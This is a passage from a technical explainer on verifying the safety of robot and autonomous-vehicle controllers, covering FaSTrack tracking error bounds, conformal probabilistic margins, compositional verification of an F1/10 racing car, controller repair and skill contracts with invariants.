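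Detection delays can reverse the order in which events reach the automaton. Suppose the software takes 0.1 seconds to recognise a and 0.5 seconds to recognise b, and the robot enters b 0.3 seconds before it enters a. The software reports a 0.4 seconds after the robot entered b, and reports b at 0.5 seconds. The automaton reads a before b and moves to Finished, although the robot broke the rule. To prevent this, the software can record when each sensor reading was taken and wait for the slowest detector before it updates the automaton. The automaton then lags behind the robot by at least that delay.

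A single false reading can have a lasting effect because the automaton stores it in its state. If a detector reports a by mistake, the automaton moves to "a done" and permits b from then on. Even a small chance of this error at each step can become a large one over a long run. If the detector instead reports b by mistake before a, the automaton moves to Failed and stays there, although the robot has done nothing wrong. A slow detector can also miss a brief visit to b, just as a violation flag that updates too rarely can.

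Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) point out in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* that even recent work on noisy labels starts from an existing labelling function. Their method learns both the labels and the reward machine from an agent's behaviour. If the agent acts differently in the same state after two different histories, those histories must have led to different machine states. A solver then searches for labels and transitions that fit all such pairs.

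They prove that histories of up to n × m² steps are enough, where n is the number of world states and m is the largest number of machine states allowed. For a grid of 25 cells and a machine of up to four states, that is 400 steps. The method can recover only distinctions that affect the agent's behaviour. If the agent acts the same whether or not it has crossed the stairwell, the solver has no basis for labelling the stairwell as a hazard.

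## FaSTrack: bounding how far a robot strays from its plan

A robot can enter a forbidden state even when its planner has labeled every state in the plan correctly, because the robot does not follow the plan exactly. Planners that must respond within a fraction of a second usually use a simplified model of the robot, such as a point that changes velocity instantly. A real drone has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways, and wind pushes it off course. Herbert, Chen and colleagues (2017) showed in *FaSTrack* how to calculate in advance the maximum distance between the robot and such a plan. Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2021) extended the method in a longer paper, also titled *FaSTrack*.

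This distance is the tracking error bound. If the whole plan stays farther than this from every obstacle, the robot avoids the obstacles for the whole action, including the parts a boundary check would skip.

### A plan that reverses faster than the robot

Suppose a plan moves along a line at 0.5 metres per second and can reverse instantly, while the robot can accelerate at no more than 2 m/s². The robot is exactly on the plan when the plan reverses. It needs half a second to reach the new velocity. In that time it slows to a stop and comes back to where it was, while the plan moves 0.25 metres away. For speed v and acceleration a, the gap is

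(2v)² / 2a = 2v²/a.

This result comes from one manoeuvre from one starting state, so it is not yet a bound for all plans. Another plan might contain a worse sequence of turns, and a better controller might have positioned the robot better before the reversal.

Even so, adding a margin for error can rule out gaps that the robot could fit through. Suppose a robot with a radius of 20 centimetres must pass through a gap one metre wide. The planner treats the robot as a point, so it enlarges the obstacle on each side by the radius plus the possible error. With an error of 25 centimetres, this leaves a strip 10 centimetres wide for the plan. With an error of 30 centimetres, it leaves no strip and the planner finds no route, although a robot flying exactly down the middle would have 30 centimetres to spare on each side.

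### The game between planner and tracker

FaSTrack uses two models of the same robot. The tracking model is the detailed one. For a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors), its state s can contain ten numbers, which give the position, the velocity, two tilt angles and the rates at which they change. The planning model is the simple one, and its state p may contain only the three position coordinates. The relative state is

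r = s − Qp,

where the matrix Q fills the missing coordinates with zeros. For the quadrotor, r contains the distance to the plan along each axis, together with the drone's own velocity, tilt and tilt rates. For a car, the software also rotates the difference so that it describes the robot as seen from the planned car.

The relative state changes according to

ṙ = g(r, uₛ, uₚ, d),

where uₛ is the robot's control, uₚ is the planner's and d is a disturbance such as wind. These relative dynamics contain no obstacles and no absolute position, so one calculation serves for every plan in every building.

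Herbert and colleagues then set up a pursuit-evasion game. One player chooses uₛ to keep the error small, and an opponent chooses uₚ and d to make it large. A real planner is not trying to escape from its own robot, but this assumption makes the answer valid for any plan the planner might produce. With ℓ(r) as a measure of error, such as the squared distance to the plan, the value function is

V(r, T) = sup over uₚ and d, inf over uₛ, of max ℓ(r(t)) for 0 ≤ t ≤ T.

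"Sup" stands for the opponent's best effort to enlarge the error, and "inf" for the tracker's best effort to shrink it. The opponent can react to the tracker's present control but not to its future ones. V measures the largest error over the run, so returning to the plan later does not cancel an earlier deviation.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is the usual way to compute V. It solves a partial differential equation backwards in time over a grid of relative states. A longer horizon T can raise V but never lower it. If the robot can keep up with the plan, V converges as T grows to a function V∞(r) that covers all future time.

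### Why the robot stays inside

A level set contains every relative state with V∞(r) ≤ c. From any of these states, the tracker can keep the error at or below c forever. The smallest c for which the set is nonempty gives the tracking error bound.

In the reversing-plan example without wind, the smallest guaranteed error is v²/a, or 12.5 centimetres, which is half the gap from the single reversal. The robot achieves it by trailing the plan by 12.5 centimetres at full speed. If the plan reverses, it passes the robot, and the robot ends up 12.5 centimetres away on the other side. A robot exactly on the plan at 0.5 metres per second has no error but lies outside this level set, because a reversal would leave it 25 centimetres away. Distance to the plan is therefore not enough to establish safety, and the software has to use the whole relative state, including speed.

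The robot stays inside because the worst error over the whole future is at least as large as the worst error from any later moment onward. V∞ therefore cannot rise while the tracker uses its best control, so a robot that starts with V∞ ≤ c keeps V∞ ≤ c. This also holds when the planner or the wind is less adversarial than the opponent in the game.

The best control also comes from V. It is the uₛ that minimises

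max over uₚ and d of ∇V · g(r, uₛ, uₚ, d),

where ∇V is the slope of V. In other words, it pushes V down as fast as possible against the worst plan and the worst wind. The software stores V and its slope in tables before the flight, so the robot only has to look up the control.

### The loop in flight

During a flight, the software repeats these steps, having first placed the starting point of the plan so that the robot is inside the bound:

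1. It senses nearby obstacles and enlarges them by the tracking error bound. It also shrinks the goal region by the bound, so that the robot is inside the goal when the plan arrives there.
2. The planner uses the simple model to choose the next planned state outside the enlarged obstacles.
3. The software computes the robot's state relative to that planned state.
4. If the relative state is near the edge of the bound, the safety controller from the table takes over. Otherwise the robot may use any controller, such as one that saves energy.

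The robot must detect obstacles early enough to avoid them. If the planning model can stop instantly, the sensor must reach at least as far as the bound plus the distance the plan can move in one planning step. If it cannot, the planner also needs a fallback trajectory.

The bound limits the robot's distance from the plan, so the planner still has to check the plan's whole path. In one of Chen and colleagues' simulations, the planner checked the plan against the enlarged obstacles only at points 0.2 seconds apart. The vehicle averaged about one metre per second, so the plan moved roughly 20 centimetres between checks and could have crossed the corner of an enlarged obstacle undetected.

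### Three simulated vehicles

Chen and colleagues tested FaSTrack in simulation on a car and two quadrotors, each with a different planning algorithm. The vehicles discovered obstacles along the way.

| | Car, 5 variables | Quadrotor, 10 variables | Quadrotor, 8 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning model | Car at constant speed | Point with limited speed | Point with limited acceleration |
| Error bound | 0.065 length units | 0.9 m | At least 1.11 m, growing with time |
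| Error in simulation | Below 0.05 | Below 0.9 m | Below 0.45 m |
| Computation beforehand | 23 hours, 2 GB | 12 hours, 300 MB | 30 hours, 17 GB |
| Planning time per update | 66 ms | 5 ms | 370 ms |

The quadrotor model has more variables than the car model but took less time to analyse because its equations separate into smaller problems. Each horizontal axis forms a problem with four variables and the vertical axis one with two, so the software never has to build a ten-dimensional grid, which would have about 800 trillion points with 31 along each axis. The car's equations do not separate in this way, and its grid had about 55 million points. Chen and colleagues describe five dimensions as the limit of what the grid method can handle.

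The ten-variable simulation is the hardest test of the bound because the simulated wind always blew in the worst direction. The error still stayed below 0.9 metres. In the other two simulations the vehicle stayed well inside its bound, as expected without an adversary, but the planner still had to leave room for the full bound. A bound of 1.11 metres rules out any passage narrower than 2.22 metres, even for a drone of no width, although the error in the flight with that bound stayed below half a metre.

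For the eight-variable quadrotor, V did not converge within the 15-second horizon, so Chen and colleagues used a bound that starts small and grows during the flight. The flight took 13.4 seconds with this bound, compared with 14.6 seconds with a constant one.

### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee holds for the robot only as far as the tracking model is accurate. A drone with a worn motor or an unplanned load may accelerate more slowly than its model. In the reversing-plan example, halving the acceleration doubles the bound.

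The bound also holds only if the wind stays within the limits the engineers set. If wind can add up to 0.1 metres per second to the robot's motion, the bound in the example rises from 12.5 to 18 centimetres. A gust that adds 0.2 metres per second would require a bound of 24.5 centimetres. A planner that uses the 18-centimetre bound has no guarantee during that gust, and the FaSTrack loop itself does not detect that the assumption has failed.

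Chen and colleagues assume that the robot senses obstacles and its own state perfectly. If its position estimate were off by five centimetres, enlarging the obstacles by another five centimetres would not fully compensate, because the safety controller would also look up the wrong relative state. They also ignore the delay between control updates. If the robot and the plan are separating at one metre per second and the controller updates every 0.1 seconds, the gap can grow by ten centimetres before the controller responds.

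Finally, the bound lasts indefinitely only if V converges. V cannot converge if the plan can permanently outrun the robot, because the gap between them then grows without limit. Designers can often fix this by slowing the planning model, but there is no general method for predicting which pairs of models will converge. When V does not converge, the guarantee ends at the horizon of the calculation.

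### Slowing down near obstacles

The bound in the example is proportional to the square of the plan's speed, so halving the speed reduces it from 12.5 to about 3 centimetres. *Parameterized Fast and Safe Tracking (FaSTrack) using DeepReach* (Jeong, Gong and colleagues, 2024) uses this relationship to let a robot move fast in open space and slowly near obstacles. The method adds the planner's speed limit to the relative state as an extra variable to get a separate bound for each speed. During the run, the robot uses the highest speed whose bound fits within half the distance to the nearest obstacle.

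When a plan slows down, the bound for the lower speed holds only if the robot is already within it. A robot trailing a fast plan by 12 centimetres, for example, is outside the 3-centimetre bound for the slower plan. The software then moves the planned position close enough to the robot to satisfy the bound and plans again from there.

The extra variables make the grid even larger, so Jeong and colleagues replace it with DeepReach, a neural network trained to satisfy the same Hamilton-Jacobi equation. Training took about ten and a half hours for a car with six variables and about 14 hours for a quadrotor with 13, three of which were speed limits. In 20 simulated runs, the car reached its goal in an average of 22.47 seconds with their method, compared with 37.31 with the original FaSTrack and 30.11 with an earlier extension that switches between several planners. None of these three methods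 caused a collision. A sampling-based controller with no safety guarantee took 10.94 seconds but collided in 35% of runs.

The original guarantee doesn't cover the network, because the proof applies to the exact V and the network only approximates it. Jeong and colleagues leave a formal probabilistic guarantee to future work. In the cases they compared, the network's bounds were larger than the grid's, which is the safe direction for an error. But 20 runs without a collision are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision rate of up to 14%.

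Errors in the unsafe direction do occur in learned reachability. Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, note that such methods can classify unsafe states as safe, and they check a learned policy for drone racing by sampling. They draw pairs of nearby starting states, apply the same controls from both and record how far the two trajectories separate. To keep the risk of a larger separation below ε, with confidence 1 − β, the number of pairs must be at least

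(2/ε)(ln(1/β) + k),

where k is the number of quantities to bound. With ε = 0.1, β = 0.001 and k = 1, this is about 158, the number they use. However, one quantity covers the separation at only one time step, and their safety certificate combines the bounds for every step of a run. By the same formula, bounding 30 steps together would take about 740 pairs.

Smith and colleagues also point out that the risk applies to starting states drawn the same way as the samples, not to the states the drone meets while racing. Outside the certified states, a fallback controller with no safety guarantee takes over. It was active in 38% of the steps they timed.

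Li, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Hierarchical Planning and Tracking*, stay closer to a proof. They train a tracking controller together with a function W of the error e (they write it V), and they require that

W(e) ≥ 1 implies dW/dt < 0

for every plan and disturbance within the limits. To leave the region where W ≤ 1, the error would have to cross W = 1 while W was rising, which this condition rules out. The same training also learns an ellipsoid that should contain this region and be as small as possible, and the planner uses the ellipsoid to enlarge the obstacles.

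Training on samples alone cannot guarantee that the condition holds everywhere, so after each round a solver searches for a combination of tracking error, plan and disturbance that violates it. If the solver finds one, the software adds it to the training data and trains again. If the solver proves that none exists, the bound holds within the range it searched, up to its numerical precision. But the procedure stops after a maximum number of rounds and returns its latest controller, even if the solver is still finding counterexamples. In a test on a car model, searching for counterexamples substantially reduced violations of the conditions in random samples.

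Li and colleagues also simulated FaSTrack's ten-variable quadrotor, with tilt commands limited to 10 degrees instead of 20. The quadrotor avoided the obstacles and stayed within its error bound in the flight they show. They have not yet tested the method on a real robot.

### Ninety per cent of steps or ninety per cent of runs

Other methods estimate the bound from recorded errors and attach a probability to it. A 90% bound can mean that the robot is within the bound at 90% of time steps, or that it stays within the bound from start to finish in 90% of runs. Only the second is a measure of how often the robot will stay within its margin for an entire action.

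In *Dynamic Tube MPC*, Compton, Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues (2024) built a per-step bound for ARCHER, a one-legged hopping robot. They object to worst-case bounds because gentle plans are easier to follow than aggressive ones. Their neural network takes the plan and the robot's recent errors and predicts a separate error limit for each of the next 50 steps. On held-out simulation data, the limits were correct at least 90% of the time. The real robot used them to pass through narrow corridors without a collision.

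If each step stays within its limit 90% of the time, a run of 50 steps has five breaches on average. As with violations in the 200-step plan, the share of runs without a breach depends on how the breaches are spread across runs. It is about 0.5% if breaches are independent and can reach 90% if they all fall in a few bad runs. After a breach, the planner can no longer rule out a collision, though there may be no obstacle nearby to hit.

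A stricter limit on the failure probability at each step can guarantee safety over a whole run. *Conformal Koopman for Embedded Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness* (Hirano and Tsukamoto, 2026) divides the failure probability permitted for the run, α, by the number of steps, K. The probability that at least one step fails is then at most K × α/K = α, even if the failures are dependent. For 95% confidence over 50 steps, each step may fail with probability at most 0.001.

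They also calculate how errors build up. If the controller reduces the existing error to a fraction γ of its size at each step and the model adds a new error of at most q, the total settles at or below q/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.8 and q = 1 centimetre, this bound is 5 centimetres. Their actual formula also has a scaling factor and applies in transformed coordinates, where a learned model of the robot is nearly linear. They tested the method in simulation and on a drone with flapping wings.

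Hirano and Tsukamoto find q by conformal prediction, a method that turns past errors into a bound on the next one. If an engineer has 99 past errors and the next one comes from the same process, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore exceeds the 95th smallest past error with a probability of at most 5%. A failure probability of 0.001 requires at least 999 past errors. Consecutive steps of one flight are a doubtful source because their errors tend to be similar.

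Conformal prediction can also treat a whole run as one observation by recording only its largest error. With 19 past runs, there is at least a 95% chance that no error in the next run exceeds the largest of the 19 recorded errors. This uses about as much data, since 19 runs of 50 steps contain 950 steps, but requires no assumption about how errors within a run are related.

*JEPA-Shield* (2026), a planner that predicts motion with a learned model, calibrates its margins this way. Its guarantee covers a new run that resembles the calibration runs, but not all the candidate plans that the planner compares before choosing one. Suppose the planner compares 1,000 candidates and the prediction error exceeds the bound for 5% of them. A plan can look attractive because the model has underestimated its danger, so the planner may pick one of those 50 far more than 5% of the time.

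*Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros, 2026) guards against this selection effect by scoring planning problems instead of single runs. A problem's score is the largest deviation at any time step, across all control sequences that solve the problem according to the model. The resulting bound covers whichever sequence the planner picks. Trying every sequence is impossible in practice, so the paper approximates the score with ten sequences per problem. The robot executes each sequence without correcting its course, so the deviation measures the model's error rather than a tracking controller's performance.

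They calibrated the bound on 100 random maps with five round obstacles each, then enlarged the obstacles and shrank the goal by the bound. For a simulated quadrotor, they tested probabilities from 30% to 90%. At 30%, about 80% of the plans reached the goal without a collision, and at 90% all of them did. A planner with no margin succeeded on about 55% of the same problems.

These percentages exclude problems for which the planner found no plan with the margin, and such problems became more common as the margin grew. Excluding them also weakens the guarantee. If the bound fails on 10% of all problems and the planner finds a plan for only half of the problems, every failure could fall in that half, and its failure rate would then be 20%.

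Natraj and colleagues state that their probability applies across planning problems, not to each task. If one problem in ten takes place in a strong wind and the robot leaves its margin in all of those windy problems, a 90% guarantee still holds.

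## A racing car verified one track segment at a time

A tracking error bound requires a planned path, which many learned controllers don't have. Instead, a neural network reads the sensors and outputs a steering angle. To check a whole run, a verifier has to compute every path that the network, the vehicle and the starting conditions allow. Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, did this in simulation for the F1/10, a small autonomous racing car. They split the track into segments and verified each one as a separate action.

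### The end of a run and everything before it

Suppose an action lasts for a time T and can start from any state in a set X₀. If x(t) is the state at time t, the reachable set and the reach tube are

Reach(X₀) = { x(T) : x(0) in X₀ },

Tube(X₀) = { x(t) : x(0) in X₀ and 0 ≤ t ≤ T }.

Take a corridor with walls 0.75 metres either side of its centre line, and a car whose sideways offset in metres is

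y(t) = y₀ + 0.9 sin(πt/T), with y₀ between −0.05 and 0.05.

At time T the sine is zero, so the reachable offsets run from −0.05 to 0.05, in the middle of the corridor. Halfway through, the sine is 1, and the tube runs from −0.05 to 0.95. The car has gone through a wall and come back, which is possible because the equation doesn't model collisions. The violation appears in the tube but not in the reachable set, so a verifier must check the tube to reject this action. It still needs the reachable set to determine whether the next action can start.

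### Pushing a set of states through a network

To compute a tube for a neural-network controller, a verifier repeats four steps, once per control interval:

1. It takes the set of states the car could be in and bounds what the sensors could read there.
2. It bounds the network's output over all those readings.
3. It pushes the set through the equations of motion, with every output in the bounds, and records everything the car could pass through.
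4. It uses the set at the end of the interval as the start of the next round.

Each step produces an over-approximation, and the second can be much larger than necessary. Suppose the car's offset x is between −10 and 10 centimetres and the network corrects half of it, so the correction is u = −x/2. The new offset, x + u, is between −5 and 5 centimetres. A verifier that bounds u separately gets a range of −5 to 5, adds it to the range of x and gets −15 to 15. The computed range grows by half even though the controller halves the offset, because the verifier doesn't track which correction goes with which offset.

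Better tools keep part of that link. Ivanov and colleagues used Verisig, which rewrites the network as a hybrid system, a model that mixes continuous motion with sudden jumps. A second tool, Flow*, combines this hybrid system with the car's equations and describes the resulting sets using polynomials with error bounds. Verisig accepts only networks with smooth activation functions, such as the hyperbolic tangent.

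The third step has to cover the time between samples. At 2 metres per second and 10 checks a second, the car travels 0.2 metres between checks. A crude way to cover this gap is to enlarge every sampled position. If the car's top speed is v and the interval is Δ, then at a time t after a sample the car is within vt of the last sampled position and within v(Δ − t) of the next, so it is never more than vΔ/2 from the nearer one. An enlargement of 10 centimetres would be enough here. Solving the equations of motion over the whole interval gives a tighter set.

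### How the sets grow

An uncertainty of 0.1 metres that grows by 5% a step reaches

0.1 × 1.05³⁰ ≈ 0.43 metres

after 30 steps, or three seconds at 10 steps a second. The simulated track is 1.5 metres wide, and the car's centre has to stay 0.15 metres from each wall, which leaves 1.2 metres. The uncertainty exceeds that after 51 steps. From then on the verifier cannot certify the run, even if every real run would stay near the centre line.

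The usual remedy is to split the starting set and compute a tube for each piece. In the steering example, n equal pieces give a combined range of ±(5 + 10/n) centimetres. The range is ±15 with one piece, ±10 with two and ±7.5 with four, and it never falls below the true spread of ±5. Splitting removes only approximation error, so it cannot help when the car's own dynamics drive nearby states apart.

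Like FaSTrack's grids, this splitting becomes unmanageable with many variables. Ten intervals per variable give 10,000 pieces for four variables and 100 trillion for fourteen. Refinement can save work by splitting only the pieces that fail, but in the worst case the number of pieces still grows exponentially.

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) concludes that the most mature and scalable tools check a single decision. Such a tool can prove that a robot never chooses "forward" when an obstacle is directly ahead, even with some sensor noise. But a policy can pass such checks at every step and still cause a collision, because small errors build up. Only three of the methods in the survey's comparison table cover more than one step. Reachability analysis over many steps becomes more conservative as the horizon grows and needs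 splitting to stay useful.

### Five kinds of segment

The simulated F1/10 has a top speed of 2.4 metres per second and a constant throttle, so its networks only steer. They take readings ten times a second from a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser rays. The track can contain five types of segment: straights, and left and right turns of 90 or 120 degrees. Ivanov and colleagues trained one controller for 90-degree right turns and another for 120-degree ones. They mirrored these for left turns and also used the 90-degree controller on straights.

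Another group of networks, the mode predictor, infers the type of segment from the LiDAR readings. It is sometimes wrong, since a sharp turn looks like a straight corridor from far away. The verification therefore covers the whole system, including the times when the wrong controller is steering.

Each segment type has an entry region and an exit region, much like the initiation set of an option and the states where it stops. An algorithm proposes these regions from simulated runs, and the verifier then has to prove two conditions:

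- **Within a segment:** from every state in the entry region, the car reaches the exit region and stays clear of the walls all the way.
- **Between segments:** every state in an exit region is also in the entry region of any segment that can come next.

Together, the two conditions keep the car safe on every track. Suppose the car starts in the entry region of the first segment. The first condition ensures that it drives safely to the exit region. The second ensures that it is then in the entry region of the next segment, whatever that segment's type, so the same argument applies. By induction, the car is safe throughout the first n segments for every n. Because the car's speed is limited, each segment takes at least some minimum time, so every moment of the drive falls within one of these segments.

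With this argument, proofs for five segment types cover all of the about 95 trillion possible sequences of 20 segments. It also limits how much the sets grow, because at each boundary the verifier drops the set it has computed and starts again from the entry region. The approximation therefore has to stay tight for only one segment. If the first condition required only that the car reach the exit region, the segments would still link up, but the proof would cover only the boundaries between them.

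The regions have to be small for this to work. The entry region the algorithm proposed is 8 centimetres wide and allows a heading error of at most a quarter of a degree. Straights need an extra argument because they can have any length. The verifier proves that the car reaches a set of offsets and headings and keeps returning to it as it moves forward. Requiring the car to stay in the set would be too strict, since a car that points slightly to the right drifts out before the network steers it back.

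### Nineteen days of computing

The verifier split each turn's entry region into pieces and ran them in parallel on an 80-core machine. Ivanov and colleagues also timed an easier version, in which the car changes controller at the exact moment it enters a segment:

| Turn | Pieces | Average hours per piece | Pieces, exact switching | Average hours per piece, exact switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
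| 90° right | 1,000 | 5.8 | 20 | 2.2 |
| 90° left | 1,000 | 7.1 | 20 | 2.4 |
| 120° right | 1,000 | 12.2 | 20 | 3.0 |
| 120° left | 1,000 | 11.4 | 20 | 2.9 |

In reality, the car may detect a new segment up to 0.1 seconds late, when it is 24 centimetres into it. The entry region therefore needs a length of 25 centimetres as well as a width, and dividing that length into half-centimetre strips multiplies the number of pieces by 50. Verifying the four turns then takes about 36,500 hours of computing instead of 208, or 19 days instead of less than three hours when using all 80 cores.

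The networks account for about 5% of this time. Most of the work comes from the LiDAR, because which wall a ray hits depends on exactly where the car is, and the verifier has to follow each case. Some pieces split into more than 70 branches and took over 60 hours. When the controller received the car's exact position instead of LiDAR readings, a turn could be verified in 24 pieces that took less than five minutes each, even with an entry region 30 centimetres wide.

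The proof covers a LiDAR with 21 rays, while the real sensor has 1,081. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) had found that Verisig could handle about 40 rays on a single turn.

The team repeated the whole procedure three or four times, with different training rewards, before the 2021 controllers passed verification. They also tried training single networks of different sizes to drive an entire track, but none completed a lap safely.

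### When failing to finish counts as an error

Verisig handles only small networks and gives no probability of failure. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) estimate that probability for a network of any size. They divide the track into a grid and measure how often the network misjudges the car's position from each grid state. They then replace the network with these error rates, which makes the car's progress a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one and chance.

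The car has 30 steps to finish a segment. If it hits a wall or runs out of steps, it enters an error state that it can never leave. The error state works like a violation flag, and the time limit also catches a car that circles forever. But the resulting error rates do not distinguish a crash from a slow run.

The next table shows the highest error probability for several tracks, if the car starts centred and facing straight ahead at least 90% of the time:

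| Track | Error probability |
|---|---|
| Four straights | 0% |
| Right, straight, straight, right | 6.0% |
| Four right turns | 6.9% |
| Four left turns | 33.8% |
| Right, straight, straight, left | 51.4% |

The car fails more often on the last track than on four consecutive left turns. The second row shows that the first three segments can contribute at most 6 percentage points to the failure rate, so the final left turn must fail at least 48% of the time. The right turn seems to leave the car in positions that suit another right turn but not a left one. A left-turn controller that works well from its usual starting positions can therefore still fail often when it follows a different segment.

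Watson and colleagues have a chaining rule too. They look for a condition on the car's starting distribution that every segment type preserves among the runs that survive. If each type then fails with probability at most ε, a track of k segments fails with probability at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

For right turns and straights, the smallest ε they found was 0.13, which gives a bound of 75% for ten segments. With left turns included, the smallest ε was 0.74, and the bound reaches 93% after two segments. These bounds are valid but too loose to justify letting the car drive. For straights alone, ε is zero, so the bound stays at zero for any length.

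The computation took about six minutes on a laptop, but the model is coarse. The car has eight possible headings and always knows which type of segment it is in. The model checks for walls only in the cell where each step ends, so a diagonal step could cut across the corner of a wall undetected. Watson and colleagues advise taking the error probabilities "with a grain of salt".

### Repairing a controller that fails verification

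Retraining a controller until it passes verification can introduce new faults while removing old ones. ReachECO, the method in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026), changes only the parts of the controller that cause verification to fail. It applies to controllers that divide the state space into finitely many cells and assign one action to each, so the verifier can look up the action instead of bounding a network's output.

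For a box of states B and an action a, let Post(B, a) be an over-approximation of the states at the end of one control step, and Tube(B, a) an over-approximation of all states up to then. The step counts as safe if

Tube(B, a) ∩ U = ∅ and Post(B, a) ∩ L = ∅.

U is the set of unsafe states. L contains U and any states from which the method has shown that a violation is unavoidable. Suppose a car is closing on another at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². It needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to avoid a collision. If the gap is 9 metres, the cars will not collide in the next tenth of a second, so the tube is clear of U, but a crash is already certain. The test against L can reject the action that led there.

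When a step fails this test, ReachECO looks for another action in the same place. If none works, it goes back one step and looks for an action there that keeps the car safe for one step longer. Two repairs may need different actions in the same cell, so a solver searches for a single assignment that satisfies every repair.

Kresse and colleagues repaired five cruise controllers in an average of 19 seconds each, given only the rule that a collision is unsafe. The repairs also raised the controllers' mean reward from 2,434 to 3,861. In another test, a car controller had no violations in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier found a possible one after three steps. Changing 39 cells took 42 seconds and was enough to certify the controller. The violation may have come from the over-approximation, or it may have been real but rare, since 1,000 clean runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with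 a violation rate of up to 0.3%. The method has so far worked on systems with few variables, and each needed its own way of computing tubes.

### Certifying the hand of a robot arm

A robot arm with seven joints has fourteen variables, a position and a speed for each joint, which is far too many for a uniform grid. *CSymPlan* (Narendra, Saini and colleagues, 2026) models only the position and velocity of the arm's hand, which takes six variables. A low-level controller computes joint torques to give the hand the requested acceleration, and the model treats any difference between the requested and actual acceleration as a bounded disturbance. Working backwards from the goal, the software marks each safe grid cell from which some acceleration leads only to marked cells, whatever the disturbance. The arm can start from any marked cell and follow the stored accelerations to the goal.

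Narendra and colleagues list the assumptions under which this guarantee carries over to the real arm:

- the grid model includes every state the hand could be in at the next sample;
- the grid versions of the safe region and the goal lie inside the real ones;
- the error in the hand's acceleration stays within the disturbance bound;
- the obstacles are where the model places them, within a safety margin;
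- that margin is large enough for the hand and its tool.

The guarantee does not cover the rest of the arm, so an elbow could hit a shelf while the hand follows a certified path. It also covers the hand's position only at the sampling times, and none of the five assumptions addresses the motion in between. An engineer could account for this motion by adding vΔ/2 to the margin.

In a simulated comparison, CSymPlan reached the goal in every trial without a violation, but a standard path planner with a separate tracking controller had violations in 10% of trials. The comparison also used the hand's sampled positions to count violations. A second version recomputes the marked cells as obstacles move. If it finds no certified action, the arm holds its position, which is safe only while nothing is moving towards it.

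### From the model to the real car

In the 2019 study, Ivanov and colleagues put twelve 21-ray controllers on a real F1/10 car. Verisig had proved that seven of them could take a right turn without coming within 30 centimetres of a wall. They ran each controller ten times through a hallway with the same dimensions as the model. With most reflective surfaces covered, the seven verified controllers avoided the walls in 64 of 70 runs and the other five in 45 of 50, so verification made almost no difference to the crash rate. With the surfaces uncovered, one verified controller crashed in all ten runs and another in eight.

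The cause was faulty LiDAR readings. When a ray strikes a reflective surface, it can bounce away, and the car then receives a reading as if there were no wall in that direction. The model does not include such readings, so the proof did not cover them.

A proof about a model applies to the real system if the real motion always stays within what the model allows, at least in every state inside the tube. Both F1/10 studies used simplified equations that predict a single path for each state and steering angle, with no allowance for error. Such an allowance is expensive. If the model is off by 1 centimetre at each step and errors grow by 5% a step, the extra uncertainty after 30 steps is

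0.01 × (1.05³⁰ − 1)/0.05 ≈ 0.66 metres.

This and the earlier 0.43 metres together nearly fill the 1.2 metres available. For a dynamics model learned from data, the allowance usually has to come from measured errors, so the guarantee is only as reliable as those measurements. CSymPlan's disturbance bound also comes from recorded motions.

In the 2019 study, the amount of splitting was more informative than the verdict about how a controller would perform in the uncovered hallway. Verisig had to cut the starting range into 0.2-centimetre pieces for the two verified controllers that did badly there. The other five needed only 0.5-centimetre pieces and avoided the walls in 45 of 50 runs. A controller that needs finer pieces tends to react more strongly to small changes in its input. The training method could also explain the difference, because one algorithm produced both bad controllers and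 another produced all five good ones.

Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the failures in simulation by deleting five rays near the turn. The verified controller that had crashed every time was then safe in only 24% of runs, compared with 75% for one of the better controllers. They tried to train a controller that could handle the missing rays, but neither algorithm produced one.

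## Contracts for robot skills: entry, exit and invariant conditions

The racing-car proof had to establish two things about each track segment: that the car reaches the exit region, and that it touches no wall on the way. Descriptions of robot skills often cover only the arrival. They then have the form of a triple, a notation that goes back to the computer scientist Tony Hoare's work on programs in 1969:

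{P} skill {Q}.

Under a Hoare triple, if the precondition P holds when the skill starts, the postcondition Q holds when it ends. The triple does not restrict what happens in between, and it guarantees nothing about a skill that never ends.

### A full cup over a keyboard

Suppose a robot arm has to move a full cup from the left end of a desk to a coaster at the right end. A keyboard lies between them, from the 40-centimetre mark to the 85-centimetre mark. The arm has two skills:

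- {full cup on the left, gripper empty} Grasp {gripper holds the full cup}
- {gripper holds the full cup} Carry {full cup on the coaster}

Both triples hold. Carry moves the cup in a straight line from the 20-centimetre mark to the 100-centimetre mark at 20 centimetres per second, so the cup's centre is above the keyboard for 2.25 of the 4 seconds. The postcondition requires a full cup, so checking it would reveal a spill, but only after the coffee was in the keyboard. If nothing spills, the check does not reveal that the cup passed over the keyboard.

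To rule this route out, an engineer can add the invariant I, "no full cup is above the keyboard", which must hold from the start of each skill to its end. Grasp keeps it and Carry breaks it. The rule for running two skills A and B in sequence is then:

if {P} A {Q} and {Q′} B {R} hold, Q implies Q′, and A and B both keep I, then {P} A, then B {R} holds and the sequence keeps I.

When two skills with different invariants run in sequence, at least one of the invariants holds at each moment, but not necessarily both. For example, an arm that stays below 10 centimetres per second in Grasp and below 30 in Carry stays below 30 overall. This assumes that the second skill starts in exactly the state where the first stopped. If the planner takes half a second to choose the second skill and the arm sags in the meantime, neither skill's invariant covers the sagging.

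The invariant refers to the full cup because a rule that kept the gripper away from the keyboard altogether would also forbid carrying a pencil over it, which is harmless.

### PLEXIL: what happens when an invariant fails

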